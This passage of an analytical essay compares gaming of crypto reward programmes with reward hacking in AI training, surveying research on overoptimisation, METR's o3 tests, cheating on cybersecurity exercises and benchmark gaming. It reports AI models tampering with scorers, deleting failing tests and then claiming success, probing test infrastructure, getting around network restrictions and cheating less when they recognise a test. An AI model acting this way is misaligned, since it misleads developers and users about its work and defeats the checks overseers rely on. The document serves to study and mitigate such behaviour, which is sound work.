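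Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding the best bar when the cost of a change is the difference between two prices, as with books. They tested it on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when they misestimated spammers' costs. With more complicated costs, the best rule is hard to compute. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, in general, it is hard even to find a rule that no small change would improve.

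Not every response to a rule is a waste. A pupil who studies to pass an exam also learns something. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the improvement that a rule f causes as

I(f) = E[Y after people respond] − E[Y before]

where Y is the quality that matters and E is the average over everyone. If I(f) is positive, the rule encourages improvement. Otherwise they call the result gaming.

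Their worked example can be applied to an exchange. Deposits make trading cheaper, which attracts volume, and the project rewards only volume. An agent can raise volume by adding deposits, which improves the market, or by trading with himself, which doesn't. The market improves by −C₁₂, where C₁₂ is negative if adding deposits and volume together costs less than adding each separately. If C₁₂ is −0.5, the agent adds half a unit of deposits and the market improves by half a unit. If it is 0, only volume rises. If it is 0.5, he withdraws half a unit of deposits while raising volume, and the market gets worse.

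A reward for volume can therefore improve a market, but only if improving the market is an easy way to raise volume. On LooksRare, traders could raise volume without improving anything by selling one picture back and forth between two accounts. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that encourages improvement is at least as hard as working out which characteristics cause which. Compound's team got the causation wrong when they took interest payments as evidence of commitment.

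Several cases fit neither model well. Both models assume a fixed set of agents, but on Polymarket one operator ran 109,142 wallets, and the number of accounts in an airdrop depends on the reward. The shared-pool model describes this better. Polymarket's traders also had no published rule to respond to. On Curve, the people whose votes decided the rewards took money from third parties, who appear in neither model. Depositors who left exchanges when rewards ended had not faked anything or neglected another task.

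### Secrecy, exclusion and cross-checks

Operators often added defences to a weak metric instead of replacing it. The simplest defence was to keep the criteria secret or announce them afterwards. Uniswap's surprise airdrop shows that this can work completely, but only until people expect another one. The proposal for dYdX Chain's launch points, posted on Goverland, cited weaknesses that traders had exploited in the old programme and warned that publishing the whole formula would make it easier to manipulate.

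Hardt and colleagues reject secrecy as a robust solution, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its results. Airdrop farmers did this when they used Hop's criteria to guess the next project's. Secrecy does make farming more expensive, because farmers have to satisfy several possible rules at once, but it also leaves honest users unable to tell what the project wants from them.

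Excluding fake traders after the fact seems to have worked for dYdX, which paid out only at the end of each epoch, but small, careful operations can escape detection. Because Chaos Labs kept its formula confidential, outsiders can't check whether the 5.4% of volume it flagged in the first season was most of the fake trading or a small part.

An independent cross-check compares the rewarded metric with an unrewarded one, such as the number of trades on LooksRare or open interest on Aster. These comparisons are easy to make and don't require knowing who owns which account. They show that something is wrong but not who is responsible, and they work only while the second metric is unrewarded.

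### Did the robust designs just have less money behind them?

A weak metric can look robust when little money is at stake, because a small reward may not be worth gaming. Yield-seekers held 18% of deposits on Compound and Aave while rewards ran and at most 3% when they didn't, so someone who had studied only the periods without rewards would have thought deposits were a good measure. Curve's votes also looked more meaningful before sponsors were spending $20 million on them in a fortnight.

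Exchange deposits remained usable even when the rewards were large. SushiSwap's rewards attracted more than $1 billion in two weeks. According to ARDC, about 30% of the STIP, or roughly $25 million, went to ordinary liquidity rewards. dYdX's market makers also made real offers, and they shared a pool that would have been worth $11.5 million every four weeks at $10 per token.

The capped rebate was also well funded. According to dYdX Foundation's *Understanding Rewards and Fees on the dYdX Chain*, 50,000 DYDX a day was available at launch. That is 1.4 million over four weeks, more than the 1.05 million the old exchange distributed in the epoch ending in December 2023. dYdX's *Trading Rewards and Rewards Module* puts the reserve at 54 million DYDX, enough for almost three years at that rate.

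Traders were receiving much less than that by the end. When token holders abolished the capped reward in 2025, dYdX said this would free 300,000 to 500,000 DYDX a month. But payments were small partly because of the cap, and a larger reserve would not have made self-trading profitable.

Two of the designs have not been tested against large rewards. DRIP's first season spent roughly $4 million over five months to reward loans over time, whereas LooksRare's pool was worth about $11 million on one January day. Open interest is expensive to fake, but it has been only a secondary factor in rewards, with an exponent of about 0.3 or less in dYdX's formula. No programme covered here has paid for open interest alone.

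## Reward hacking in AI systems: the measured record

AI developers also reward proxies for goals they can't measure directly. For example, a developer who wants a model to write working software may score it on how many tests its programs pass. Reward hacking, the AI counterpart of gaming a metric, occurs when an AI system scores well on its training or test signal in a way its designers did not intend.

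In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a grader scores each attempt. The training program then adjusts the model to produce more attempts like the high-scoring ones, regardless of how those attempts earned their scores.

Suppose a model tampers with the tests in 1% of its attempts and always passes when it does, while its honest attempts pass 30% of the time. If each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to its average score, tampering grows to 55% of attempts after four rounds and 93% after six. If honest attempts pass 90% of the time, tampering reaches only about 2% after six rounds. Real training takes smaller, noisier steps and also improves the honest attempts, but hacking should still spread fastest on tasks the model can rarely solve.

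### The overoptimisation curves

No test can check whether an answer to an open question is helpful. Developers therefore train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and then train the main model to score well with it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a model is optimised too far against a reward model. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

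They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. To measure how far either method had moved the answers away from the original model's, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when two models give every answer the same probability, and for best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score R followed

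best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly it wears off. The table shows the best-of-n curve for the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
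| 1 million | 12.8 | 1.02 |

The proxy score keeps rising after the gold score peaks. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A language model five times as large gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Penalising divergence, a common safeguard, had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though this result may depend on the training settings. The regressional variant of Goodhart's law, with independent, normally distributed noise, cannot explain the decline after the peak, because under it the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall.

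Later work extended the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on people's comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the amount of data. In their model, it cannot exceed

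σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in the true quality of answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K is larger than the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the limit. More data raises it very slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%.

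Aouad and colleagues tested that range with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. Their square-root-of-logarithm curve explained 97 to 99% of the variation in peak gold scores when the labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fit almost as well, so the exact form of the curve is less certain than the slow growth. They used a model in place of human judges and have not yet tested the curve with human preferences.

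### METR's tests of o3

The curves show quality declining gradually. A model that can write and run code may instead get a perfect score without doing the task.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) documents many cases, mostly involving OpenAI's model o3. In one task, METR, which evaluates AI models, asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated, and returned that. It also disabled the function the scorer needed to time it properly. In another task, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always gave full marks.

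The rate of reward hacking depended heavily on the tasks. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large collection of tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, it was more than 43 times as common, which implies at least 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests that the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because the model could read the whole scoring function, or because those tasks were harder.

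These rates are probably too low, because METR's detection methods each miss some cases. METR inspected unusually high scores by hand on RE-Bench, and on HCAST it had another model flag suspicious runs for people to review. When METR tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, both found the same two cases of hacking. The flagging model also found two that the check of high scores missed, and that check found one that the flagging model missed.

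Misunderstanding the task explains only some of the cases. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics chip task followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably said that its actions did follow the user's intention. People who took METR's tests earned money for high scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. However, these people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

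How quickly gaming appears differs between AI systems and the crypto programmes. METR's tests gave o3 no reward for a high score, so it had probably learned to hack during training. In most runs of one experiment, the model's first output already described a plan to hack. An outside tester may therefore see no delay before a model starts gaming, however long the behaviour took to develop in training.

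### Cheating on cybersecurity tests

In July 2026, a larger audit, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises, once under each of three prompts, and examined all 1,518 runs individually. Each exercise required a model to break into a practice system and find hidden text called a flag. Some models looked up published solutions online or read the flag from files in the test's own infrastructure.

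With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average. But 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so the models solved only 26.1% of the exercises honestly. Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold, and one model did not cheat at all.

Earlier audits had made the problem look minor. Kouremetis cites one that found cheating in 3.4% of successful runs, less than a tenth of the new figure. The UK's AI Security Institute got a result closer to his. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked.

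### Rates for current models

Where researchers have run the same test on an older and a newer model, the newer one has usually done better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) gives results from a set of honeypots, tasks that deliberately offer an easy way to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, and Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model, in about 30%. A report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) also found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

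These rates are hard to interpret without knowing the test that produced them. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model hacked 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems. A companion summary, *Section 4a*, reports that during training the model tried to get around network restrictions in only about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. These are different kinds of misconduct, but the tasks also differ. A model can pass an impossible problem only by cheating, whereas most training tasks presumably have an honest solution.

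A low average rate of reward hacking can also hide a faulty task that teaches a model to hack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 successfully cheated in training at or near the lowest rates of any recent model. But some of its computer-use training environments accidentally rewarded it for guessing login credentials, and related hacking then appeared in environments outside the training set. Anthropic audited all its computer-use environments and removed the faulty ones from future training runs, so the fix did not affect Mythos 5.1.

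Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions and found that coding agents seriously misrepresented their success to users in about 2% of them. One agent that was converting a set of tests deleted one it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the set.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of files. In two thirds of runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four fifths of those, or roughly half of all runs, it did not tell the user. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in runs with misleading reports as in runs where they opened every file. Nobody was scoring the agents in Zhang's sessions, so calling this reward hacking stretches the term. But a grader who reads only the final report would reward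 the same behaviour.

### Benchmarks that developers gamed or wore out

Developers also have reasons to raise a model's score. The website Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of visitors, who compare pairs of anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

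If 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by normally distributed error, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations too high, even if nobody cheats and every vote is sincere. This is best-of-n sampling with a leaderboard as the proxy.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, lost its usefulness in a different way. A model's fix counts as correct if it passes the problem's tests. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026 because, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

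These faults make each other worse. Suppose a tenth of the tests reject correct fixes because they require a detail missing from the problem description. A model that solves the problems without having memorised the original fixes will reach at most about 90%, while one that has memorised them can score higher. Near the top of the scale, a better score may then reflect memorisation rather than skill, even if no developer meant to cheat.

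OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. A day later, a post called *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* agreed with OpenAI about the old benchmark but argued that the replacement had more serious problems.

### Telling models not to cheat

The easiest remedy is to change the instructions, and it has become more effective. In 2025, METR tested four added instructions on a task that o3 often hacked, running each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference. When told that the work would help scientists and have real consequences, o3 still planned to hack in 14 of 20 runs.

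*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a small replication, found that o3 hacked in all ten runs with the original prompt but in three of ten with a changed one. The difference is too large to put down to chance, so the prompt's wording evidently affects how often o3 hacks.

The table gives results for newer models. The Claude figures come from the summary of Anthropic's card, and the figures for the cybersecurity exercises are Kouremetis's measure of how prone the models were to cheating.

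| Models and tasks | Ordinary prompt | Prompt against cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 models, cybersecurity exercises | 33.0% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, impossible coding problems | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, impossible coding problems | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, impossible computer-use tasks | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, impossible computer-use tasks | 13.3% | 3.8% |

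Kouremetis's strictest prompt listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more than before, though some of those increases may be due to chance because each model had only 23 runs per prompt. Cheating also shifted from web searches toward probing the test's infrastructure, which suggests that a list of forbidden actions works best on the actions it names.

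### Checking the work and repairing the tests

Another approach is to check solutions with tests the model has never seen. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, compared such held-out tests with a language model acting as judge. The judge was very good at spotting clear cases, and the held-out tests added little.

GSO is a benchmark that asks models to make software run faster. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* had GPT-5 judge each solution several times and took the majority verdict, which classed about 30% of solutions as hacks. GSO's correctness tests caught about two fifths of these hacks, and the rest made up 18% of all attempts. Such tests can miss hacks because a program can give the right output and still cheat on speed, as o3's graphics chip program did.

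METR throws out the score when it catches a model hacking. Penalising detected hacks in training is more controversial. METR warns that this may teach a model to hack in ways that are harder to notice, and would rather use the detector to find and fix flaws in the scoring code. Anthropic made this kind of repair when it removed the environments that rewarded credential guessing.

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) argue that repairs can never fully eliminate reward hacking. They apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of measured and unmeasured tasks to an AI agent that puts weight λ on the score and 1 − λ on what the designer values.

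Suppose two qualities are equally valuable and each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, but only one counts towards the score, where it is weighted correctly. The best split of effort is 50:50. If λ is 0.5, the agent spends 80% of its effort on the scored quality and the total value falls by 5%. If λ is 0.9, it spends 99% and the loss is 23%.

Wang and Huang add that the problem should grow as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. An agent with 10 tools has 45 pairs, and one with 100 has 4,950. If developers add tests only in proportion to the number of tools, the tests cover a shrinking share of these interactions.

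The proof is sound, but it treats λ as fixed. Training can lower λ, and then the same gap in the tests does less damage. The falling rates for newer models are consistent with this.

### Do the newest models cheat less, or only in tests?

Alternatively, newer models may have become better at recognising tests. On one honeypot task, peralice added a line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%.

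*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports results from Anthropic's own audits. A judge model reviewed readings of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity and flagged 43% of audit transcripts as cases where awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

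OpenAI similarly cautions about its own results in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), noting that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

The improvement is probably partly real, since Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 even without the added line. But it may not extend far beyond honeypots. peralice also gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary benchmark task with known scoring flaws, and the model exploited them. After a couple of days of testing, peralice tentatively concluded that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

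## What carries over from crypto rewards to training AI, and what does not

Few writers have compared crypto rewards with AI training, and those who have say little about liquidity mining. In *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More*, Ethereum co-founder Buterin (2016) argued that both fields try to govern smart, unpredictable agents with "very simple and dumb" rules. He called crypto a "live experiment" from which anyone could learn. At a 2023 workshop, *From Asimov's Laws to Ethereum's Protocol*, Phil Daian proposed using cryptocurrencies as an adversarial sandbox for testing theories about agents. Owocki (2026), in *Aligned Economic Systems*, compares reward hacking to companies raising profits by polluting, and describes crypto funding rounds as alignment experiments. Buterin and Owocki rely on general similarities and don't compare measurements from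 the two fields.

Spelled out, the argument by analogy runs as follows.

1. Crypto projects and AI developers both reward a measurable proxy because they can't measure the goal itself.
2. Traders and AI models both change their behaviour in response to the reward.
3. Traders usually gamed a proxy when it paid more than it cost to fake, and they found new methods after repairs.
4. AI models will therefore game their proxies in much the same way.
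5. Designs that stopped traders from gaming should also stop models.

The first three statements are well supported. The last two require the stronger assumption that traders and models respond to rewards in the same way. The prediction about gaming depends less on this assumption than the one about remedies does.

### Where the two records agree

Models search for gaps between a metric and the goal it stands for. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning exploited gaps in regulations without being told to, because doing so raised their reward. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose training rewarded surface features of its answers and did not penalise it for avoiding a conclusion. The model learned to write longer answers, with more citations and jargon, that never committed to anything. On 84 held-out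 examples, its score rose but its answers were no more correct.

The condition for gaming differs slightly, though. A trader fakes volume when the reward exceeds the cost, since he would otherwise earn nothing. In training, a hack becomes more common when it scores better than the model's other attempts, but the model must first produce it by chance. If one attempt in 100,000 produces a particular hack, 10,000 attempts have only about a 10% chance of finding it, while a million are almost certain to. A flaw in the reward that did no harm in a short training run can therefore matter in a long one.

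Repairs also move the gaming elsewhere, as when Compound's farmers went from USDT to BAT to DAI. Schilbe's *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism* describes a contest on Bittensor, a crypto network that pays tokens for AI work. Developers submitted shopping agents, and the best agent earned tokens. Within weeks, the leading agents scored over 90% by matching each query to a stored product number instead of shopping. When the operators looked for stored answers, some developers disguised them with a simple cipher, and others planted keywords from the test problems.

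The operators then began re-testing qualifiers on hidden problems and had a separate model judge each agent's reasoning. According to Schilbe, agents that did well on the public problems in the first three races also did well on the hidden ones. This is the operator's own account, and it covers only three races. Because people wrote these agents for money, the case is better evidence of how entrants game an AI benchmark than of what a model would do by itself.

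The hidden problems worked because nobody could prepare for them. Similarly, open interest was a useful check on Aster's volume while traders earned points for volume. Each hidden problem becomes public once the contest has used it, so the daily races need a constant supply of new ones. An AI developer can keep tests secret for longer, but they lose their value if the developer repeatedly picks the version of the model that scores best on them, because that optimises for the hidden score too.

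Gamed activity can have value in crypto, but this is only partly true in AI training. A farmer's deposit reduced slippage whatever his motive, while o3's rigged scoring function was useless. Milder gaming can still yield better answers. In the overoptimisation experiments, answers chosen for a high proxy score were better than the original model's over a long range of optimisation, though the proxy increasingly exaggerated the improvement.

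### Where traders and models differ

Farmers want money and can read the reward rule, while a trained model may not be aiming at its score. *Take Goodhart Seriously* gives three reasons why training doesn't produce a model that fully satisfies its stated objective. The model can't represent every possible strategy, it learns from a limited sample of situations, and training stops short of the best available solution. Still, selecting for high scores can be enough to make such a model behave like the agents in Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial variant of Goodhart's law.

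A model is less likely than a farmer to exploit a flaw the first time it encounters one, unless it can read and understand the scoring code, as o3 could. It is also more likely to keep exploiting a flaw when there is nothing to gain. Compound's farmers abandoned BAT within days of the rule change, whereas o3 hacked METR's tests with no reward at stake.

Some accounts don't rely on motives. *Alignment as Equilibrium Design* treats incentives as determining which behaviours training reinforces, without claiming that the model weighs rewards and punishments. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) uses criminologists' theories of rule-breaking to form hypotheses about when models cheat, without calling the models offenders. Such accounts may be enough to predict behaviour under a known grader, but a developer can't use them to predict which habits will persist once the grader is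 gone.

Farmers also choose which programmes to join, as yield-seekers did when they flocked to Aave. No outside specialists join a training run, so gaming is less likely at the start. But training makes the highest-scoring behaviour more common, and every copy of the finished model inherits it, so a hack can end up more widespread than any farming technique. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) cites evidence from production that hacking learned in one environment can generalise to broader misalignment.

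A developer can restore a version of the model from before the reward hacking began, repair the grader and train again. A protocol can't retrain its users, and a farmer it excludes can open another account for free. Gaming is therefore less likely to last in AI, if somebody notices it. If the developer restores the old model but doesn't repair the grader, the model will probably learn the same hack again.

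A model in training pays no fees and posts no collateral, which makes it more likely to game its metric. A wash trader, by contrast, has to spend his own money on every fake trade.

### A fee cap for a model graded on tests

dYdX Chain defeated self-trading without having to detect it, by paying back at most 0.9n of a net fee of n. To copy this, a developer might charge a model n points for each attempt at a programming task and award 0.9n points if its program passes the tests. A model that tampers with the tests then finishes with −0.1n.

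A training rule that makes gaming the score a net loss can do the same to honest work. An honest trader accepts a small loss on dYdX because she wants the position she is buying, but a model in training gets nothing from a working program apart from the score, so the rule gives it no reason to prefer honest work. If it can decline the task without a penalty, declining scores better than either gaming or honest work. The legal model in *Better Call Reward* similarly learned to avoid conclusions when there was no penalty for doing so.

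Applying the same penalty to every attempt, including refusals, has no effect either. Many training methods compare each attempt's score with the average score of several attempts at the same task. With n = 1, four attempts might score as follows.

| Attempt | Score without the charge | Relative to average | Score with the charge | Relative to average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest pass | 0.9 | +0.45 | −0.1 | +0.45 |
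| Pass by tampering | 0.9 | +0.45 | −0.1 | +0.45 |
| Honest failure | 0 | −0.45 | −1.0 | −0.45 |
| Refusal | 0 | −0.45 | −1.0 | −0.45 |

The charge cancels out, so training reinforces tampering as strongly as before. Charging for computing time could reinforce tampering even more, because tampering with a test is often quicker than solving the problem.

The charge therefore has to fall mainly on cheats, so they have to be detected. *Quantum-Resilient Decentralized AI Economies* (2026) proposes a network in which AI providers put up a bond and lose part of it if validators catch them cheating. The lower the chance of detection, the larger the bond has to be. The equivalent for a model is to deduct D points whenever a detector flags an attempt.

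Suppose honest attempts earn 0.3 points on average and tampering always earns 1. The detector catches tampering with probability p and wrongly flags honest attempts with probability f. Honest work scores better only if 0.3 − fD is greater than 1 − pD, which means

D > 0.7 / (p − f)

If the detector catches half of all tampering and wrongly flags 2% of honest attempts, a deduction of 1.5 points is enough. If it catches only 5% of tampering, the deduction has to exceed 23 points. False alarms then bring the average score for honest work below −0.1, so a model that can decline for zero points does best by declining. The deduction also favours tampering that the detector misses, so the detection rate may fall as training continues. dYdX's cap needed no detector, so it avoided this problem.

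A closer counterpart exists where an evaluator can check the work exactly. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes a network that pays people to carry out parts of an AI training run. Its validators repeat part of a participant's computation, and participants don't know when they are being watched. Formal verification, in which a program checks a mathematical proof, goes further because a sound checker rejects every false proof. But it covers only what somebody has managed to specify. Buterin notes that one can prove a system will not take a certain action within seven days, but not that it is honest in general.

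### Reward hacking as an incomplete contract

No employment contract can list everything an employer wants, and a reward model has the same limitation. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) credits Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) with first explaining reward hacking this way. Wang and Huang turned the idea into a theorem in March 2026. They assume that good work has several qualities, the evaluation covers only some of them, the agent responds to the evaluation, and the agent has limited resources. From this they prove that the agent puts too little effort into the qualities the evaluation leaves out.

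To predict where the effort goes, they calculate a distortion index for each quality:

D = λr/w + (1 − λ)

Here w is the quality's value to the designer, r is the quality's weight in the score (zero if nobody scores it), and λ is still the weight the agent puts on the score. A suggested way to estimate λ is to compare the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. The theory requires only that the agent behave as if it were maximising something.

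Suppose three qualities are equally valuable, λ is 0.5, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. Ideally, each would get a third of the effort.

| Quality | Value (w) | Weight in score (r) | Index (D) | Share of effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pleasing the user | 1 | 3 | 2.0 | 70% |
| Accuracy | 1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 25% |
| Admitting doubt | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 4% |

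This is how Wang and Huang explain sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. The accuracy row is a counterexample to their claim that a scored quality with an index above 1 gets too much effort. The score overweights accuracy, yet accuracy gets less than a third of the effort because the score overweights pleasing the user even more. The index is useful for ranking equally valuable qualities, but a value above 1 doesn't show that a quality is getting enough effort.

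The theorem treats the evaluation as fixed. Wang and Huang conjecture that beyond some level of capability, B*, an agent will also spend effort on making its work harder to evaluate. They reason that a weak agent gains a lot from honest effort, but these gains shrink as it becomes more capable, until it gains more by weakening the evaluation. Just above B*, a more capable agent could leave the designer worse off, which they call a capability trap.

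The conjecture is unproved. It assumes that evaluations become less accurate as agents become more capable, and the argument for B* has an unverified step about how the net benefit of manipulation changes with capability.

In both crypto rewards and AI training, access to the evaluation seems to matter as well as capability. o3 could already replace a scoring function in 2025, which is cruder than the manipulation in the conjecture. On Curve, Mochi used other people's deposits to buy votes on where rewards went, which took money more than skill. A weak agent may also gain little from honest effort if the task is too hard for it, so it could have reason to attack the evaluation even when its capability is well below B*.

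### Is the proxy to blame?

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) attributes reward hacking to the evaluator, arguing that the gap between score and quality is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimiser intends. That suggests building a better proxy. Neth instead blames maximising, starting from a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about proxies that omit some features of the world. When resources are limited, maximising such a proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because any resources still spent on that feature could have raised the proxy instead. For example, a university department that maximises its number of publications ends up publishing variations of the same paper.

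Whether this does harm depends on what was there before. Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when the present state has more than the minimum of some omitted feature and every state with the minimum would be worse. A new exchange with empty pools may not meet this condition, but a capable AI model probably does, because it already has many useful qualities that no test covers. The theorem is about the end point of maximisation, so it doesn't rule out large gains along the way.

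People who think better metrics can be enough have a good case if the developer can keep revising the metric and stop training in time. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems by Skalse and colleagues about unhackable proxies, where a higher proxy score never comes with a lower true score. The only such proxies are trivial or equivalent to the true goal when the set of possible strategies is large and continuous, but a useful one exists for a finite set under a mild technical condition.

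Practical methods aim for less than perfection. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that maximising its repaired proxy does no worse than a chosen reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains against a set of plausible proxies, so that a flaw in one matters less. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) identifies a benign case, in which a metric becomes less informative at high values but pursuing it still maximises the goal.

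*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) presents the best case on the other side. It describes a hypothetical coding agent that runs an electricity grid and earns a higher score for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. A developer could patch either fault after finding it, but could not list every such fault in advance.

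Marklund and colleagues' main theorem sets a minimum for how much information a safe objective must contain about the designer's preferences. The minimum is roughly the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designer must list before one of them is likely to be achievable. They suggest that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

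The size of this minimum depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. Suppose safety requires a value of 0.5, optimising an unrelated objective would achieve about 0.01, and each outcome has a one in a billion chance of being achievable. The formula then gives about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. A developer could easily supply that much, but meeting the minimum doesn't guarantee safety. The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. An extension allows for groups of equally valuable outcomes, but real preferences probably follow broader patterns that a model can learn.

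Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, gently optimising a suitable proxy can improve on the starting point even if the proxy contains very little information. They call this Goldilocks' law. Both sides can therefore accept moderate optimisation of an imperfect metric, but they still disagree about whether a developer can tell when to stop. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Neth recommends stopping when true value begins to fall, but concedes that this is hard to observe and that the harm may come late.

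To notice the decline, a developer needs a measure that training doesn't reward and that works even if the model recognises it. Fable 5.2, for example, cheated far less on a honeypot task when it was described in the prompt as part of a benchmark.
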